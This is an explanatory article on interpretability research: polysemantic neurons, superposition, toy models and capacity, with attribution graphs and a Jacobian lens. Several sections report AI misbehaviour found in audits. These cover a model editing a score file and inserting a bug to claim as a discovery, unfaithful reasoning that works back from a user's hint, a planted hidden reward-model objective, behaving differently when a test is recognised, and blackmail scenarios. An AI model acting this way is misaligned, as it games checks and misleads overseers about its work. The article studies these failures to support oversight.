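# Interpretability as a safety tool, and whether clean neurons in one place mean mixed ones elsewhere

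## Neurons, features and what it means to interpret a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them gradually to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, over many examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, engineers therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

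Many researchers believe that AI systems would be safer if people could tell from a model's internals why it made a decision. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but they often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes one remedy, a 2022 design change that gave a language model more neurons with a single meaning but made other neurons harder to interpret. How serious that drawback is depends partly on what people mean by a neuron, a feature and an explanation.

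### How a layer turns inputs into activations

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. The neurons in dispute are mostly in the MLP.

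A neuron is one unit of such a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. If the incoming list is (2, 1), the weights are 1 and −3, and the bias is 0.5, the total is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. If the list is (2, 0) instead, the activation is 2.5.

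For the whole MLP the formula is

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the incoming list, each row of W₁ holds one neuron's weights, b₁ holds the biases and σ is the nonlinear function. The expression σ(W₁h + b₁) is the list of activations, one per neuron. W₂ and b₂ convert the activations into what the layer adds to the stream.

### Features, and the hope of one neuron for each

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". A stricter definition has been hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary blend of two properties is as good a feature as either property alone, which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a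 protein-folding model uses but no chemist has noticed. They worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, so that a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the model does about it.

A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each token. These define a point in a 512-dimensional space, and many features seem to correspond to directions in that space. A feature's direction specifies how much each neuron's activation rises or falls when the feature is present. When two features are present, these changes add. A monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one feature, is the convenient case in which the feature's direction involves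 just that neuron.

Researchers had reasons to hope for the convenient case. One came from neuroscience, where the dominant view for about a century was that understanding a brain means understanding the responses of its individual neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes this view's successes, including the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Artificial networks then seemed to provide similar evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also set weights by hand based on their understanding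 of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like the original detectors.

If researchers know where features are, they can study the connections between them. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights linking them a circuit when together they carry out a recognisable step of computation. In InceptionV1, they traced how features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into one for a dog's head. Language models also have circuits, and their parts need not be MLP neurons. When a small model reads the sequence A B C A B, one attention component copies each token's identity into the next position, so C's position records that B came before it. At the second B, another component attends to that position and raises the probability that C comes next.

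Whether it makes sense to interpret single neurons depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. If you apply any reversible linear transformation to those numbers and adjust the next set of weights to undo it, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every number now means something else. No axis of that space is therefore special, and the same is true of the residual stream.

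Inside the MLP, the choice of axes affects the result because the nonlinearity, ReLU, acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have totals of (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, where a basis is the set of axes used to describe a point. This gives training some tendency to line features up with neurons, but features often don't line up with them.

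### Mixed neurons, and one proposed cause

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, examines a very small language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. You can't tell from the neuron's activation which of the four is present, and switching it off could disrupt how the model handles all of them.

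A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated features is polysemantic. Black and colleagues show one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings that nobody can consider separately.

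Mixed neurons are easy to miscount. People often label a neuron by reading the inputs that excite it most, but Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic on that evidence, and that their other meanings appear only at lower activations. The word "seemingly" also matters in the definition, because what looks like a mixture may be a single property that the observer has no name for yet. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, but these neurons turned out to help detect the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

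Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under this hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes errors when several features are active together, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare, so the extra storage can be worth the errors. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and they remark that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they rarely occur together.

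If superposition occurs, some neurons must be mixed, or polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But mixed neurons can also occur without superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. The simplest alternative is that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations that can move up or down from a resting level, with one feature raising both and a second raising one and lowering the other. The two features' directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere, and there are no more features than neurons, yet each neuron responds to both features. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the directions of the features, without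 reference to neurons. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction but then, for brevity, uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition".

Neurons can also become mixed without superposition or rotation. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model always gets A right but must guess among three tokens on the other three quarters of inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though superposition is impossible in this model.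 The group had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic, so removing superposition does not guarantee neurons that people can interpret.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose a model recommends that a bank refuse a loan, and the bank asks it why. The answer may be fluent and sensible, but it is another output of the same network, and its fluency does not show that the reasons given led to the recommendation. The case for asking anyway rests on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that under suitable questioning, a model can draw on internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. They count it among the field's unproven assumptions.

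The bank could instead buy a model built so that its steps can be read. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must first estimate a fixed list of named concepts (steady income, existing debts) and then decide from those estimates, so the explanation is part of how it decides. The model loses accuracy when the list omits something that matters. Later variants let the bottleneck carry extra information besides the named concepts, which recovers the accuracy but, as Barez and colleagues note, allows uninterpretable information to leak through. This is the worry about clean neurons on a small scale, because the labelled concepts stay readable while some of the computation happens outside them. Other designs name no concepts in advance and only restrict the network's structure, for instance by allowing few connections or few active neurons, in the hope that the features it learns will be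 easier to find.

The remaining option, mechanistic interpretability, is to reverse-engineer an ordinary model. Analysts study its activations and weights, propose that certain features and circuits produced the refusal, and then have to show that they did. This can give the most detailed account of the three options, but it takes a lot of work, and the account may still be wrong or incomplete.

All three kinds of account need to be faithful, meaning that they name what actually caused the output. A persuasive explanation may not be faithful. Barez and colleagues mention research on methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a classifier's output, and some of these methods proved insensitive to the classifier's weights. Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. A simple classifier trained on the activations might predict an applicant's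 sex with high accuracy even though the model doesn't use it in the decision.

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that they had extracted from their small model with a second network and interpreted as "Arabic script". They already had good observational evidence, since Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. They then set the feature to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed value, and the text it generated fitted their interpretation.

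A circuit is usually expected to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. It is necessary if the behaviour deteriorates when researchers disable it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they leave the circuit alone and replace everything outside it with activations from a run on a different input. Few circuits fully meet both conditions. Models often have several routes to the same output, so disabling one real cause may change little. Similarly, if pushing on one direction makes a model refuse requests, that direction is a cause of refusal, but not necessarily the only one. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

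## The case that interpretable models are safer

The safety argument for interpretability starts from systems that perform well for a bad reason. The science magazine Nautilus describes a medical example in which Caruana and colleagues wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. One of their systems produced rules that people could read. According to these rules, patients with asthma were at lower risk than others, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real because the hospital sent these patients to intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could do without intensive care would have removed the cause of the good results. Caruana and colleagues were sure that their neural networks had learned the same pattern, but it would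 have been much harder to notice there.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Tests of behaviour cover only some of the situations that a model will meet.
2. Two models can behave alike in all the tested situations for different reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.
3. A model's internals can reveal which reason is at work.
4. People who know the reason can predict what the model will do, correct it, or contest its decisions.

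Few people dispute that tests are incomplete or that similar behaviour can have different causes. The asthma rule, for example, would probably have done well on any test that used the same hospital's records. The safety case needs evidence that researchers can find those causes inside a large neural network, and that finding them helps.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument in full in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, as saying that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei concludes that developers cannot reliably predict when a model will act against their intentions, and so struggle to rule it out. He considers behavioural tests especially weak evidence about deception, and compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but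 isn't reliable.

He also thinks this ignorance has polarised the debate about AI risk. Some people find it convincing that training could produce deceptive or power-seeking models, others find it laughable, and nobody can settle the question by observing a model as it reasons deceptively. He sees other benefits to understanding models too. Developers now discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) only by trying it, but knowledge of the internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. And mortgage lenders can't use such models at all, because the law can require an explanation for each decision and the models are opaque.

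These benefits are still mostly hopes. Amodei's long-term aim is something like a brain scan for AI that would be highly likely to detect a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he admitted there was still a gap between identifying concepts in a model and reducing any of these risks. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

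Barez and colleagues see the same problem but are more cautious about interpretability as the solution. They argue that standard safety measures, such as training on human ratings and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. In their survey of whether understanding a model makes it safer, they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

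### Tracing one answer from input to output

Much of the evidence that a model's internals can reveal its reasons comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from similar sentences in its training data. Both routes give the same answer, but a model that had only memorised it might fail on a less familiar city.

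Following the computation neuron by neuron would be hard because the neurons are typically polysemantic. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), therefore introduces a "replacement model", which swaps the original's MLPs for more interpretable parts. Researchers build it by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLPs do using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating mixed features after training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features across all layers.

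The features reproduce the original model only approximately. For each prompt, the researchers add an error term that makes up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. This gives them an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose connections are these contributions. They discard the nodes that matter little and manually group the rest by meaning.

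In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas. So the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

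Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When they inserted places other than US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

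This is good evidence that a representation of the state is one cause of the answer to this prompt. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased sample of the successes. Even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model moved information from one word to another. An experienced analyst usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture of a single graph, and longer to validate it, which is manageable for research but slow for routine monitoring.

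### Why reading the model's own reasoning is not enough

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text takes far less work than tracing circuits, but it can be incomplete or misleading, which adds to the need to examine the model's internals.

Lindsey and colleagues compared cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning did and did not match its computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly, and then multiplication by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5.

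If that explanation is correct, a different suggestion from the user should produce a different "calculation". When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the number the user had proposed. In the square root problem, suggestions did not change the final answer. Knowing the reason therefore let the researchers predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which is one of the benefits that advocates of interpretability promise. But the example was artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. They also could not say why the model used the hint, because that depends on the attention patterns.

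When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people and other programs were less able to detect misconduct by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Still, the company took the trend seriously and concluded that it was important to develop ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

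Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

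If chains of thought become less informative, researchers will need more evidence from other sources about a model's reasons. This would make interpretability more valuable if it works, but it is not evidence that it works.

### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

Researchers can test whether interpretability can find a dangerous motive by creating a model that has one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective involving reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional study, which claimed that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

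The model then began to act on biases it had read about but had never been trained to satisfy. For example, when asked for a poem, it would write one and add a rhyme about having written it. Its behaviour therefore seemed to come from a general objective of scoring well with reward models rather than from separate habits.

Marks and colleagues tested whether teams of auditors could discover an objective planted in a model. Some teams could only query the model, while others also had access to its internals. According to Amodei, several teams succeeded, and some of these used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging because the auditors had to find the problem rather than confirm a known one. But the result doesn't show that the tools were necessary, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident in ordinary training.

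Lindsey and colleagues, who unlike the auditors knew the model's objective, later traced how it affected the model's answers. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost exclusively on passages about the fictional study or the biases it described. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which happened to relate to one of the biases. Training appears to have tied the objective to the model's role as an assistant, so that it was present whatever the user asked.

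They suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether the features caused the odd behaviour. The probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%. On another prompt, the model listed some top law schools and then gave unrelated advice. In 50 samples, 42% told the user to call emergency services after witnessing a crime, and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, those shares fell to 6% and 0%.

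In a third example, the model was asked for the best soup ingredient and answered "chocolate", a habit it had learned through direct training. The features for the hidden objective contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features that had developed their own connections to "chocolate". An auditor who found the objective and assumed it explained everything would have missed the separate habit.

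Lindsey and colleagues were optimistic about using such methods in safety audits but warned against exaggerating how ready the methods were. They thought their own method would very likely miss an important computation in some cases. They wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a more recent method, the Jacobian lens, for finding a narrower set of internal representations. These represent concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. The lens converts the residual stream at a given layer into a ranked list of words.

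To build the lens, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the last layer. For a layer l, they calculate

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the list of numbers at layer l and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table that records how much each number in the second list changes when someone nudges each number in the first. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The researchers can then read a particular activation h with the formula

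word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token, norm is the rescaling it applies just before that, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts helps separate this general tendency from the special use of a concept in one context.

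The researchers then changed these representations to see whether the model used them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens's list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" in four questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed accordingly, so the different computations seem to use the same representation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

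The readable representations account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. They also showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

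The lens may therefore work best on harmful plans that require some deliberation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through these representations, just as the fluent Spanish did not. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

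### Using the lens to audit models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. It could try blackmail, but did not in any of 180 runs. When the model read about the affair, the lens's list included "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". Before that, the list had included "fake" and "fictional".

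This raised the question of whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments that indicate an artificial situation, and repeated the experiment. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), but in the great majority it still declined, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong. So recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour but not the only one. Behavioural tests can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a situation it takes to be real.

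The lens also produced evidence of the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. At the start of the model's responses, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25, even when the question was neutral, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older technique that reads each layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer, found neither word in the model with the objective.

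Results from another deliberately misaligned model are harder to interpret. Other researchers had trained it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then let it learn to cheat in practice. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and started each response with "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly, while a comparison model showed almost none. But these words were already prominent after the training on documents, before the model received any reward for cheating, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject rather than an intention to cheat.

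Evidence from commercial models is more relevant to everyday safety work. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and the tests they ran. Gurnee and colleagues re-examined an incident from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the test, an automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results containing reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model didn't mention these reports and instead described some invented progress in interpretability.

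While the model was processing the search results, the lens's list was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it. That would explain why it ignored the results, though not why it made up other news. Someone who read only the transcript might suspect instead that the model was hiding bad news about its maker.

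The researchers also applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared around the sentence in which it decided to make the change. In another, the model failed to find a bug in a large program, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything suggesting deception.

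Anyone who read the full record of these cases could see that the model had done something wrong. The lens mainly added evidence about whether it was a mistake. Auditors might use that evidence to decide what to fix, since a model that misunderstands a task needs different training from one that represents its own data as fake. A reliable alarm would also have to detect misconduct that leaves no visible trace, without going off when a model merely thinks about fraud, for instance while reviewing someone else's accounts.

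Knowledge of the internals can also suggest new ways to correct a model. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed and added a question asking it to reflect, for example on what the most honest next step would be. They trained it to answer based on Anthropic's written principles for the model, but not to carry out the tasks. Afterwards, it behaved dishonestly less often in Anthropic's evaluations, even when nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens's list during these tasks, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

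## The argument that a clean neuron in one place leaves a mixed one elsewhere

The attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens both work around mixed neurons. A more direct remedy would be a model whose neurons each have one meaning, so an auditor could list its features by going through its neurons. Elhage and colleagues think a complete list of features would be a powerful tool for safety. Researchers might then be able to show that no feature for deception takes part in a particular circuit, which is a stronger claim than saying nobody has seen one there.

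If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, reserving a neuron for one feature leaves fewer neurons for the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes a model simple enough to show this by hand.

### The toy model

The model compresses a list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then reconstructs the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

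Each number xᵢ is the strength of one feature, with 0 meaning that the feature is absent. W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Its column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer h. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each feature back along the direction in which it stored it. The list b holds one bias per feature, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

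L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how heavily errors in that feature count.

The researchers generate the inputs themselves. Each feature is absent with probability S, its sparsity, and present with probability p = 1 − S. When present, it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. You can think of the input x as the activations of a larger, ideal model with a neuron for every feature. The experiment tests whether a smaller layer can hold the same information. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the toy model a "model organism" for superposition and points out that it assumes from the start that features are directions.

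The ReLU at the end turns out to be essential. Without it, and with a slightly different distribution of inputs, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here |Wᵢ| is the length of a feature's direction. The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features at full length, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second sum is interference. The product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero if the two directions are at right angles, and otherwise the presence of one feature distorts the reconstruction of the other. In this linear model, the interference from an extra feature always at least cancels its benefit, so the model gains nothing by storing more features than there are dimensions. ReLU can make extra features worthwhile because it removes the error when one feature's presence pushes an absent feature's reconstruction below zero.

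### Two features and one hidden unit

Suppose a model has two equally important features (I = 1 for both) and one hidden unit. One option is to store only x₁, with W = (1, 0). The model then reconstructs x₁ perfectly and outputs a constant for x₂. The best constant is the mean, p/2, which makes the expected squared error equal to the variance of x₂. Since the square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, this variance is p/3 − p²/4.

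The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden unit then holds x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is absent, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, the hidden unit holds 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, both too low by 0.4. When both features are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, there are two such errors, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

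| Probability p that a feature is present | Cost of storing one feature | Cost of sharing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing produces less error when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which happens when p is below 4/7. The advantage grows quickly as the features become rarer, because the error from ignoring a feature falls roughly in proportion to p, while the error from collisions falls with p². Many features in language models are far rarer than any in the table. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about modestly prominent people, including several of the paper's authors, and would expect such people to come up less than once in a million tokens.

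The best use of the unit also depends on how important each feature is. Keep p at 0.1 and let the second feature have importance I while the first stays at 1. Sharing then gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. By the same arithmetic as before, sharing gives the lowest loss if I is between about 0.06 and 17.5. Below that range it is better to ignore the second feature, and above it, to give it the whole unit.

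Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes by training models. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The models' treatment of the second feature changed abruptly between regions, which they call a phase change. They also calculated the loss of each option, and the boundaries appeared where one option's loss fell below another's.

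Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind who replicated some of these results, solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases and found that the best weights can move smoothly from a dedicated unit to a shared one. He also found a third arrangement when both features are common and important, in which they have nearly equal weights of the same sign, so the model can reconstruct only their average. A unit can therefore be mixed even when the features are too common for the model to benefit from giving them opposite directions.

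Larger toy models follow a similar pattern. A model with 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions gives each of the five most important features its own dimension if all features are always present. As features become rarer, the less important ones start to share dimensions, and eventually every feature does. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where they don't interfere with each other, while features that usually occur together tend to be at right angles. This would help explain why the meanings of a mixed neuron so often seem unrelated.

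### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a way to count how much room each feature takes up. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the layer devotes to the feature. If no other feature overlaps with it, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and its capacity is 1. Each of two features stored in opposite directions has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = ½. A feature that the model ignores has capacity 0.

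The capacities add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, with each row rescaled to length 1. The square of the i-th entry in row i is then Cᵢ. Because W has only m rows, the n rescaled rows all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The i-th entry of any length-1 vector in that subspace is at most the length of the projection of the i-th unit axis vector onto the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. Over all n axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

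Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three equally important features. It can spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart. With directions of length 1, the dot product of each pair is −½, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. It can also give the first feature its own axis and put the other two at opposite ends of the remaining axis, for capacities of 1, ½ and ½. The capacities add up to 2 in both arrangements.

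If the two axes are neurons, the second arrangement has a clean neuron and a mixed one. Both neurons are mixed in the even arrangement, however you rotate the triangle, so the mixing in the other neuron is not new. Cleaning one neuron frees the first feature from interference and concentrates the interference in the other two features, each of which drops from ⅔ of a dimension to ½.

The same calculation applies to a layer of any size. Suppose a layer has m neurons and n features, and k of the neurons each represent only one feature. The other n − k features have to fit into m − k dimensions, so their average capacity is at most (m − k)/(n − k), which is less than m/n whenever there are more features than neurons. With 100 neurons and 400 features, the average is at most a quarter of a dimension. If 50 neurons become clean, the remaining 350 features share 50 dimensions, and their average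 is at most a seventh.

Which features get a full dimension depends on how much each one reduces the loss. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as dividing a fixed total capacity among features. At the lowest loss, giving a little more capacity to any feature that shares space would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even at capacity 1, and it gets none if the reduction would be smaller than this even at capacity 0. If each increment of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss more than the last, sharing is never optimal, and every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

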